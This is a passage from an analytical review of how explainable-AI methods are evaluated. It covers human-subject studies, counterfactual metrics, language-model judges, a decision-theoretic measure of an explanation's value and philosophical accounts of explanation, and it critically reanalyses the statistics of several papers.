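| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The top three methods for huskies and wolves were significantly better than no explanation. For leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better. No method helped with the foxes.

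Colin and colleagues compared these scores with Deletion, a common faithfulness metric that removes the most important pixels first, and found it a poor guide to usefulness. Some of the methods that did best on Deletion were among the least useful for the huskies and the leaves. The researchers suggest that too much focus on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful.

This last suggestion goes further than the evidence. Each scenario had only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The experiment also used only one faithfulness metric, Deletion, which has the usual problem that removing pixels produces strange images. The results show that a good Deletion score does not guarantee usefulness, but they don't establish that people can manage without faithfulness. The maps that ignored the model gave little or no help.

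In the fox example, a faithful explanation might not help because a heat map can correctly show that the model relies on the ears without showing whether it responds to pointed ears or round ones. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, and this similarity was much more closely related to usefulness than the Deletion score was. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model. That restriction seems to matter a great deal, because people can only use what they can see and understand.

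### Do metrics for counterfactuals predict ratings?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested the weaker claim that computed metrics predict which explanations people rate highly. They generated counterfactuals for models that predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They selected 85 of these counterfactuals (30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease) and scored each on seven metrics.

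| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total distance from the original input |
| Closeness | Average distance from the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new outcome under the model, times its probability under another model |
| Trust score | Distance from the nearest other class, divided by distance from the predicted class |
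| Completeness | Share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to changed features |

The trust score does not measure whether anyone trusts the explanation. "Completeness" also has yet another meaning here. If the top five features have SHAP values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the counterfactual changes those with 5 and 3, its completeness is (5 + 3)/15, or 0.53.

Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people recruited online rate 12 counterfactuals each, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

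Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in size. Some correlations within individual datasets were stronger, but they were inconsistent. Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset (−0.38 to −0.64), while diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings in the obesity dataset (0.37 to 0.52). No metric correlated significantly with any rating in the heart disease dataset.

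Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom results to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But on their rating scale, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no". Unless they reversed the ratings before the analysis, which the paper does not mention, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes. Either way, diversity correlated with the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so a standard could not reward high diversity or low diversity everywhere.

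They also tested whether several metrics together could predict the ratings, using all 127 possible combinations and several kinds of statistical model. The best kind had an average R² of −0.47 on counterfactuals not used to fit it, which is worse than always predicting the average rating. They describe one case in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best combination there used three metrics and had an R² of 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

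That is weaker evidence against combining metrics than it may seem. Each statistical model learned from only 20 to 24 counterfactuals, and with so few examples, extra metrics can make predictions worse even if they contain useful information. Within a single dataset, the study also had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was at least 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use, but the study could have missed correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

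Noise in the ratings also limits how strongly any metric could correlate with them. Participants did not agree much, and averaging their ratings only partly removes this noise. If the average ratings had a reliability of 0.5, for example, a metric that perfectly measured what people value would correlate with them at only about √0.5, or 0.71.

The most important limitation is that participants rated the counterfactuals but didn't have to use them for anything. How well a metric predicts ratings may therefore not show how well it identifies the explanations that help people most.

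### Satisfied with an empty explanation

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people are more satisfied with helpful explanations than with empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group received only these answers. A second group also received *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, for example, that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits for this person. A third group also received *actionable* explanations, for example, that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then faced ten new cases without help.

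| | No explanation | Empty | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, actionable explanations produced significantly smaller errors than empty ones. People given actionable explanations also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than people given no explanation, but the difference in average error between these two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The two results can differ because the bonus reached zero at an error of four years, so errors beyond that raised the average error without reducing the bonus further.

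The groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. They also didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session or in how much the explanations seemed to help, but the data on these two measures were too noisy to establish that the groups were equal. People who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to have lower error, with a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error. People who were doing well seem to have noticed, but the questionnaire responses didn't show which explanations were better.

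The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests ways of evaluating explanations, not explanation methods. The system was also an accurate calculator, so learning to predict it was the same as learning to do the task. If a credit model makes mistakes, someone could learn to predict it very well without getting any better at judging applicants.

### Predicting an AI's decision and making one's own

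In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had already found a gap between these two skills. They showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain level. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

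In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation in front of them. Of the 65 who also saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. The prediction task had not revealed this difference, and most people in the second experiment who saw explanations preferred the kind that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

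The researchers suspect the reason is effort. Someone who has to predict an AI's decision must study the explanation, but someone making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. This fits the idea that talking through the explanations made people pay attention to them, though 11 people is a very small group.

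A simulatability score may therefore overstate how much an explanation will help a busy loan officer. It is probably a better guide for an auditor, whose job is to study the model.

### Language models in place of people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models as judges. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to take the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or ordinary user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability. To check the ratings, they had 48 people rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. GPT-5.4's average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.693.

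This figure comes from only 32 pairs of averages, for four explanations and eight qualities. Pooling the qualities may have inflated it, just as pooling datasets can inflate the agreement between metrics. Across the whole study, the language model's average ratings ranged from 2.89 for actionability to 5.70 for clarity, and people's ratings may follow the same pattern even if people disagree with the model about which explanation is best. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from −0.894 for actionability to 1 for transparency. With only four explanations, these correlations are very weak evidence, because two random rankings of four items are identical one time in 24.

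The language model rated faithfulness without being able to query the model behind the explanations, but its instructions named the explanation method and the type of model. SHAP got the highest faithfulness ratings, which may partly reflect its reputation. Across SHAP and LIME explanations, the ratings had a correlation of only −0.127 with a metric based on removing the most important features first.

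Even perfect agreement with people's ratings would not show that a language model can identify useful explanations. In the Social Security experiment, people were as satisfied with an agent that gave empty explanations as with one that gave helpful ones, and a model that reproduced their answers would also rate the two equally. Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using the model's ratings to screen many explanations and choose which to test with people, rather than to replace human studies. This seems reasonable as long as the screening doesn't discard the useful explanations.

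Language models can also replace human participants in simulatability experiments. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models may do well without using the explanations. In one task, a language model had to predict how a classifier would identify people's professions from their biographies. On several datasets, it predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs when given only the task and the names of the classes. Half of the classifier's outputs were mistakes, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the language model had to match at least 40% of the mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed its predictions very little. On one set of professions, its predictions were exactly as accurate with an explanation that presented words such as "professor" as evidence against "dentist" as with one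 that presented words such as "teeth" as evidence for it.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. When Poché and colleagues did this, the best scores came from explanations that only named the predicted class. These explanations revealed which label stood for which profession, but contained nothing about how the explained model worked. The team recommends including such an explanation in every test as a warning sign, along with difficult tasks, several language models and many cases that the explained model gets wrong. Their language models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, but might also be better at solving the task directly.

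### Validating a metric for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating each metric as a hypothesis about one task. Researchers would have to show that people do that task better when explanations score higher, rather than assume that compact or stable explanations are better. For the credit model, the hypothesis might be that loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes when its rationales score higher on comprehensiveness.

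To test this, researchers would give officers files with rationales that cover a wide range of scores, and count the mistakes the officers catch. Some officers should receive no explanation and others an empty one, to rule out the effect of merely having something to read. The rationales should also be equally long, because longer ones tend to score higher on comprehensiveness and their extra detail might itself help the officers. Finally, the researchers should check that the metric predicts performance with rationales not used in the original analysis.

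Such a study needs many different explanations as well as many people. Colin and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people but could correlate them with faithfulness across only six methods in each scenario. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that 25 to 30 explanations are enough to detect only a strong relationship. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, so testing 30 methods would cost about $1,500 with participants recruited online and far more with loan officers.

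The approach also needs a definition of success. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 58.8% of respondents wanted explanations to enhance trust, but an explanation that increases trust in a bad credit model has failed. The researchers would have to replace that goal with one such as helping people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Hsia and colleagues showed with their wrapper that developers can raise a score without improving the explanation, so a metric would need to be checked again once people start to optimise for it. Moshkovitz and colleagues see validated metrics as a cheaper complement to human studies, not a full replacement.

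### Carrying a validated metric to another task

If every metric needed a new study for every task, a common standard would offer little beyond shared terms and a shared procedure, so it would help to know when one study can support a metric elsewhere. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) found little evidence on how the properties of explanations relate to their value in real use. They cite work by Liao and colleagues in which experts and users ranked properties differently for different tasks, whatever the subject area. This suggests that a metric validated for catching mistakes in lending might also work for catching mistakes in medicine, but not for advising refused applicants. However, the rankings are opinions about what matters rather than measurements of what helped.

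The other evidence is less encouraging because results varied between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues' participants did the same task with mushrooms as with obesity, yet the correlations between metrics and ratings changed sign. Across the three datasets, the correlation between a metric and a rating had an average standard deviation of 0.31. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so some of this variation is probably real. If so, a metric with an average correlation of 0.3 could easily be useless on the next dataset. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, plain gradients tied for last among the six methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves.

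Knowing why a metric works would make it easier to predict where it will work. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues adapt a framework from research on recommender systems that measures the steps between an explanation's score and its usefulness, such as whether users notice a property of the explanation and how it affects their experience. Suppose compact explanations help loan officers because the officers have only two minutes per file. A compactness score should then also predict what helps other people who are short of time, but there would be little reason to expect it to predict what helps an auditor who has a week. Colin and colleagues' results with foxes suggest a similar condition for heat maps, which may stop helping when the highlighted parts look alike in both classes. Evaluators could check for this before recruiting participants, although the evidence for this condition comes from only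 three scenarios.

It would be reasonable to expect a metric to carry over to a new task if it had predicted performance on several tasks that differed in such conditions, and if the new task fell within the range they covered. The readers would also need similar expertise and similar reasons to pay attention, since Buçinca and colleagues reversed people's preferences just by changing what they had to do with the same photographs. Even then, it would be sensible to run a small study on the new task with high-scoring, low-scoring and empty explanations.

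## Measuring usefulness as better decisions

A validated metric predicts how well people will do with an explanation, but an evaluator could also try to formalise "doing well" directly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) is probably the strongest attempt. It treats an explanation as information for someone who has to choose an action, and defines the explanation's value as how much it improves the expected outcome of that choice.

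### A decision task and its ceiling

The framework comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. An evaluator first defines a *decision problem*: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a utility function u(a, s) that scores action a in state s, and a prior, the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case. The evaluator then turns this into a *decision task* by adding data on how often each state occurs alongside each piece of information, such as a scan, a prediction or an explanation.

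One example is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. Suppose that a biopsy pays 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy pays 0.5 either way, since nobody then finds out whether the disease was there. If 40% of patients have the disease, ordering a biopsy for everyone pays 0.4 on average and ordering none pays 0.5. The *baseline* is the best that anyone can do without looking at individual patients, so here it is 0.5:

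R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

Now suppose that the patients' features, such as their age and scan, divide them into two equal groups with different risks.

| Group | Risk of disease | Average payoff from a biopsy | Payoff from no biopsy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Biopsy |
| Low risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No biopsy |

An ideal reasoner knows these risks and always takes the best action, which pays ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the *benchmark*. For any information V, it is the average payoff from choosing the best action for each value v that V can take:

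R_V = E_v[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V = v]].

The *theoretic value of explanation* is R_X − R_∅, where X stands for the features. Here it is 0.1, so no explanation of these features can lift a doctor more than 0.1 above the baseline. Evaluators can calculate this value before they recruit anyone, and if it is tiny, they should probably choose another task. Another example is estimating a home's sale price from its age, building material and number of bedrooms. These features reduce an ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points, so an explanation could help a lot.

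The formula for the theoretic value has no term for the explanation. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this ceiling depends on the task, not on the explanation method. SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual for the same patients all have the same theoretic value, so it can show whether comparing them is worthwhile, but not which would perform best.

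The ceiling also depends heavily on the payoffs. An earlier version of the biopsy example assigned 0 to a biopsy that finds the disease, −100 to an unnecessary biopsy and −10 to no biopsy. With those payoffs, a biopsy makes sense only if the risk is above 90%. Neither group's risk is that high, so the ideal reasoner never orders a biopsy and the features are worth nothing, even though the patients and their scans are the same.

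Evaluators who disagree about the payoffs can repeat the calculation for several of them. In the table above, if the payoff for no biopsy were 0.4, the theoretic value would be 0.15. At 0.6 it would be 0.05, and at 0.7 or more it would be zero. Hullman and colleagues suggest reporting the worst case over a family of utility functions, which differ in how high the risk must be before the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. Someone still has to rule out some of these functions as unreasonable, because if the family includes every possible switching point, the worst case is always zero, since at the extremes no evidence would change the decision.

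### What people already know and what they do

Doctors usually do better than the baseline without any help. Suppose a doctor judges by eye which group a patient belongs to, is right 80% of the time in both groups, and orders a biopsy for everyone who seems high-risk. Half of all patients then get a biopsy, and their average risk is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Each decision not to biopsy scores 0.5, so the doctor's average score is 0.54.

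The *human-complementary value* measures how much useful information the features contain beyond what people's own judgements already reflect:

R_{H∪X} − R_H,

where H is the human judgement. An ideal reasoner who saw only this doctor's judgements would get 0.54, and one who also saw the features would get 0.6, so the human-complementary value is 0.06. In the housing example it is 9 points, compared with a theoretic value of 24.2, because people's own price estimates already reflected much of what the features reveal.

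The *behavioural value* is the difference between how well people actually do with the explanation and how well they do without it. If an explanation helped the doctor identify the right group 90% of the time, the average payoff would rise to 0.57. The behavioural value would then be 0.03, half of the 0.06 available. A study that measured only the 0.03 would leave it unclear whether the explanation was weak or the task had little room for improvement.

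The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people start below the baseline. For example, a doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone would average 0.4. If an explanation raised that to 0.57, the gain would be 0.17, even though the task's theoretic value is 0.1. The framework uses the ideal reasoner only for comparison. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a companion paper, notes that people are not required to reason like one.

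These values are in each task's own units, so 0.03 in the biopsy task cannot be compared with 9 points of pricing error. An evaluator could instead report the share of the available improvement that people achieved, which is 50% for the doctor. That would be closer to a common scale, although two evaluators who chose different payoffs could still report different shares for the same explanation.

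To measure the behavioural value, researchers need to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that reveals them in stages within the same decision. Participants also need to know what they are trying to achieve. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. For example, if researchers did not tell a doctor the payoffs in the biopsy task, the doctor might assume that missing a disease is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. It would then be sensible to order a biopsy for everyone, but the researchers would record an average of 0.4 and conclude that the doctor did worse than someone who never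 looked at a patient.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Most explanation methods compute the explanation z from the input x and the prediction ŷ. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has x and ŷ. They use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as good as another, but Bayes' rule is enough to show the idea:

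p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(z | x, ŷ, s) / p(z | x, ŷ).

For a given x and ŷ, the method can produce only one explanation. Its probability is therefore 1 whether or not the patient has the disease, and the last two terms cancel. The reasoner's beliefs stay the same after seeing z, so the best action and its expected payoff stay the same too:

R_{X∪Ŷ∪Z} = R_{X∪Ŷ}.

The same holds for methods with a random element, such as LIME, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the disease. By the same argument, the prediction itself is useless to an ideal reasoner who has all the features used to make it.

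Explanations can still help real doctors because, unlike the ideal reasoner, they don't know exactly how every feature relates to the disease and they make mistakes. Some may have only a rough idea of what a scan implies, perhaps because working it out would take too long, and a highlighted region could give them a shortcut. Others may have the right beliefs but act on them inconsistently, and an explanation could help them judge when the model's prediction is likely to be right. But someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the disease can't tell whether a highlighted region makes sense, and would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

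Hullman suggests asking people for their beliefs as well as their decisions, which helps to show what went wrong. If a doctor estimates a 40% risk for every patient, the explanation has not conveyed the information in the scan. If the doctor correctly estimates a 70% risk but doesn't order the biopsy, the explanation has conveyed the information, but the doctor has failed to act on it.

Given the proof, it is reasonable to expect anyone who proposes an explanation method to state what people get wrong without it. The proof does not apply when the decision-maker can't see all of the model's inputs. If a credit model uses 200 fields and the loan officer's screen shows ten of them, an explanation that mentions one of the other 190 can give even an ideal reasoner new information.

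### Real and random heat maps

Hullman and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment from Lai and Tan's (2018) *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews were fake, and a simple model could identify them with 87% accuracy. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the model's prediction, but not how accurate the model was, were right 61.9% of the time. They would have been right 87% of the time if they had always followed the model, so they missed out on an improvement of at least 25 percentage points.

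Compared with the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 0.10 when people also saw a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights in the model. It rose by 0.08 when they saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. But it also rose by 0.07 when the heat map highlighted words at random.

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They seem to have worked by persuading people to follow the model, which participants did 73.4% of the time with random heat maps and 78.7% with real ones. In a yes-or-no task, the effect of following a model more often is

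change in accuracy = a × c − (1 − a) × w,

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the increase in how often people follow its correct predictions, and w is the increase for its wrong ones. If both increase by the same amount t, accuracy changes by (2a − 1)t, which is 0.74t for this model. The 5.3 extra points of following with real heat maps would therefore add about 3.9 points of accuracy, even if people were no better at spotting the model's mistakes. The actual difference between real and random heat maps was about 3 points, and with 80 people in each group, some or all of that could be chance.

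Lai and Tan interpret participants' greater tendency to follow the model when shown real heat maps rather than random ones as a sign that they learned something from the real ones beyond a placebo effect. That may be so, but people can follow a model more often without knowing when to follow it. Participants followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones when the heat maps were random, but not when they were real. Telling participants in one sentence that the model was about 87% accurate improved their own accuracy slightly more than the real heat maps did.

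The 0.07 gain therefore depends on having a good model and people who trusted it too little. If the model had been right only 40% of the time, the same increase in trust would have made decisions worse. The result also shows that an explanation can have behavioural value, as defined, even when it has nothing to do with the model. Decorative highlights that people mistake for reasons could pass a standard that relied on this value alone. The standard would also need to require faithfulness, and a comparison with a random explanation as well as with no explanation.

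Hullman and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations highlighted parts of the text, chosen by experts in some conditions, but had almost no effect on accuracy. This could mean that the highlights conveyed nothing useful, or that people didn't need them to tell a review's sentiment. The human-complementary value helps to separate these possibilities, because a value near zero would mean that a better explanation would not have helped either.

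More persuasive explanations may not lead to better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones, which can cancel out the benefit of relying more on an accurate model. For example, if a model is right 75% of the time and people follow its correct predictions 4 percentage points more often but its wrong ones 12 points more often, the formula above gives a net effect on accuracy of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0.

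### An audit with a language model as the judge

Hullman and colleagues also tested explanations from sparse autoencoders. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue a piece of text. The judge saw the original text and the continuation, then decided whether the toxic model had written the continuation. In some conditions the judge also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features from the autoencoder. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

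This task is promising for explanations of a model's internals because the unknown state is the model itself. Both models could produce the same harmless sentence with different internal activity. If the autoencoder reads the activity of the model under test, the explanation can contain information absent from the input and output, so the proof of redundancy does not apply.

However, the experiment used a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than people to make the judgements, and Qwen had also written the descriptions of the features. The experiment can show whether those descriptions help Qwen, but not whether they would help a human auditor, who might find them harder to interpret or might notice things that Qwen misses. The medical demonstration has a similar gap, because a rule-based program produced the doctors' decisions from radiology reports.

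The instructions to Qwen also differed in more than the explanation. Only the version with features told Qwen that it was a security analyst examining a language model, so any difference in accuracy could come partly from the role. Neither version stated how often the toxic model appeared or how the answers would be scored, although Hullman's own advice is that participants need to know both. Qwen was also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as whether it had learned from toxic comments. These problems would be easy to fix, and they are easy to notice because the framework requires researchers to write down the state, the signals and the scoring rule.

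### What a large set of experiments shows

These reanalyses cover only a few tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes (differences in average performance divided by the standard deviation), which Hullman and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies.

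On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, although there were signs that journals had favoured studies showing such gains. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made little difference to either result.

| | Number of effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI |
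|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

These results are good evidence against assuming that an explanation will improve decisions just because it is there. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations, but that seems premature. The table mostly compares different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so it does not isolate the effect of the explanations. It also pools every kind of explanation, and helpful ones could offset harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them are informative about current language models.

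Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For pictures of birds, people were correct 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

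Heat maps helped participants in the deception experiment, but those who saw them still did much worse than the model. A positive behavioural value shows that an explanation helps the person making the decision, but not that a person should be making it. There may be good reasons to keep a person involved, such as a legal requirement or the need to catch rare but very serious errors. An evaluator who cares about those errors has to account for how serious they are in the utility function.

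### What the calculation requires

The framework needs a true state that someone can eventually observe. A lender rarely finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a doctor who doesn't order a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had the disease. For the medical demonstration, Hullman and colleagues used blood test results as the true state for heart problems, so the quality of their benchmark is limited by the accuracy of those tests.

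It also needs enough representative data to estimate how the information relates to the state. This is difficult for scans and text because every case is different. An ideal reasoner fitted to such data could match each scan to its outcome and appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the reasoner does about as well on held-out data. But the grouping affects the benchmark, which would fall to 0.5 if the high-risk and low-risk patients from the biopsy example were put in one group. Explanations would then seem unable to improve decisions, and doctors who saw the full scans could score above the supposed maximum. Hullman and colleagues recommend showing participants the same grouped information that went into the benchmark, which would make the comparison fairer but the task less like the doctor's real work. They accept that for some decisions, such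 as which unusual start-up to invest in, past data may be a poor guide however much of it there is.

Finally, the framework needs a utility function, which can be hard to write even for a familiar use. In their example of advice to a refused loan applicant, the applicant chooses a new application and the utility is

u = −(desired prediction − new prediction)².

This measures only whether the new application would succeed. Doubling one's income counts as no harder than asking for a smaller loan, and it makes no difference whether the applicant could afford the repayments. An evaluator can include difficulty and affordability, but would have to decide how much each should count and whose interests the measure should reflect.

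Some uses of explanations lack one or more of these ingredients. A scientist exploring a model for ideas may not be able to list the possible states in advance, since the aim is to find one that nobody had thought of. Someone who objects that a loan decision was unjust may disagree with the lender about what the right decision would have been, and no dataset can settle that. Or suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of a past bankruptcy. If the record might be wrong, the evaluator can treat disputing it as an action and calculate what the explanation is worth. If the record is right and the applicant can do nothing about it, the explanation cannot improve any decision, so its value in this framework is zero, although many people would still say the applicant should be told the reason.

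## What remains a matter of judgement

There are several reasons to doubt that any formula can fully capture how useful an explanation is to people. The refused applicant, for example, can do nothing about a past bankruptcy. Usefulness also seems to depend on who is asking and why, people can feel they understand when they don't, and developers may learn to game whatever evaluators measure. Each objection has a serious reply, which usually involves adding something to the formula.

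### The same rule can help or not

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) imagine a model that predicts traffic congestion at a junction from camera images. Its one simple rule is that activity in a certain patch of one camera's picture makes congestion more likely. If the patch shows a main road to the junction, a traffic engineer can work out that the model may become unreliable when roadworks divert the cars. If it shows a car park in another part of the city, the engineer has no idea what to infer. The rule is equally faithful and compact in both cases, so metrics for those properties can't detect the difference.

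How good an explanation is depends on the question being asked as well as on what the listener knows. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that why-questions come with an unstated contrast. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate it, or why he ate an apple rather than some other food. Someone refused a loan may be asking why a colleague got one, or why the lender didn't offer a smaller sum. The computer scientist Tim Miller made such contrasts central to explainable AI in a 2019 review of social science research.

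Van Fraassen also used the example of a fatal carriage accident. A physician might attribute the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to careless driving, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that what counts as relevant depends on the context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this allows anything to explain anything, as long as someone picks a suitable notion of relevance.

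Like Merry and colleagues, Nyrup and Robinson tie explainability to an audience and a purpose, but their test is whether someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences. They apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. Its developers called it interpretable, partly because it is a linear formula with only nine inputs. Nyrup and Robinson argue that the claim can't be assessed until someone specifies an audience and a purpose. The claim is plausible for neuroscientists doing further research, who already study the brain areas behind several of the inputs, but it doesn't follow that the model is explainable to a family deciding whether to withdraw life support.

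### Making the listener part of the formula

If usefulness depends on the listener, a formula could include the listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start with someone who has asked why something happened, thinks that several causal accounts are possible and has a decision to make. Their model then has three steps:

1. A *literal listener* hears "because of X", rules out every account in which X was not a cause, and chooses the action that looks best given the rest.
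2. A *speaker* who knows the true account picks the statement that would lead the literal listener to the best result, minus a cost for statements that are long or obscure.
3. A *pragmatic listener* knows how the speaker chooses, and so also draws conclusions from what the speaker left out.

The goodness of a statement m is then

goodness(m) = payoff after hearing m − payoff without any explanation,

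where both terms are the pragmatic listener's expected payoffs in the true situation. This resembles the behavioural value of an explanation, but it comes from a model of the listener instead of an experiment.

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob lives nearby under a thatched roof and has to decide whether to replace it. Replacing it has a value of 0 whatever caused the fire. Keeping it has a value of 1 if the drought alone caused the fire and −1 if the thatch contributed at all.

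Suppose Bob is initially 70% sure that the drought alone caused the fire, and gives a 10% chance to each of three other possibilities: the thatch alone caused it, both were needed, or either would have been enough. Keeping the roof then has an average payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so without an explanation he keeps it, and his actual payoff is −1. If Alice tells him that the thatch was a cause, he replaces the roof and gets 0, so her explanation is worth 1. If she tells him, just as truthfully, that the drought was a cause, he keeps the roof and her explanation is worth 0.

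Harding and colleagues give the four possibilities equal odds instead. Keeping the roof then has an average payoff of −0.5, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace it without asking anyone. Even the statement about the thatch would be worth nothing to him. With those odds, their ranking of the two statements depends on Bob sometimes choosing the worse option. The same true statement about the fire can therefore be worth 1 or 0, depending on what the listener believed beforehand.

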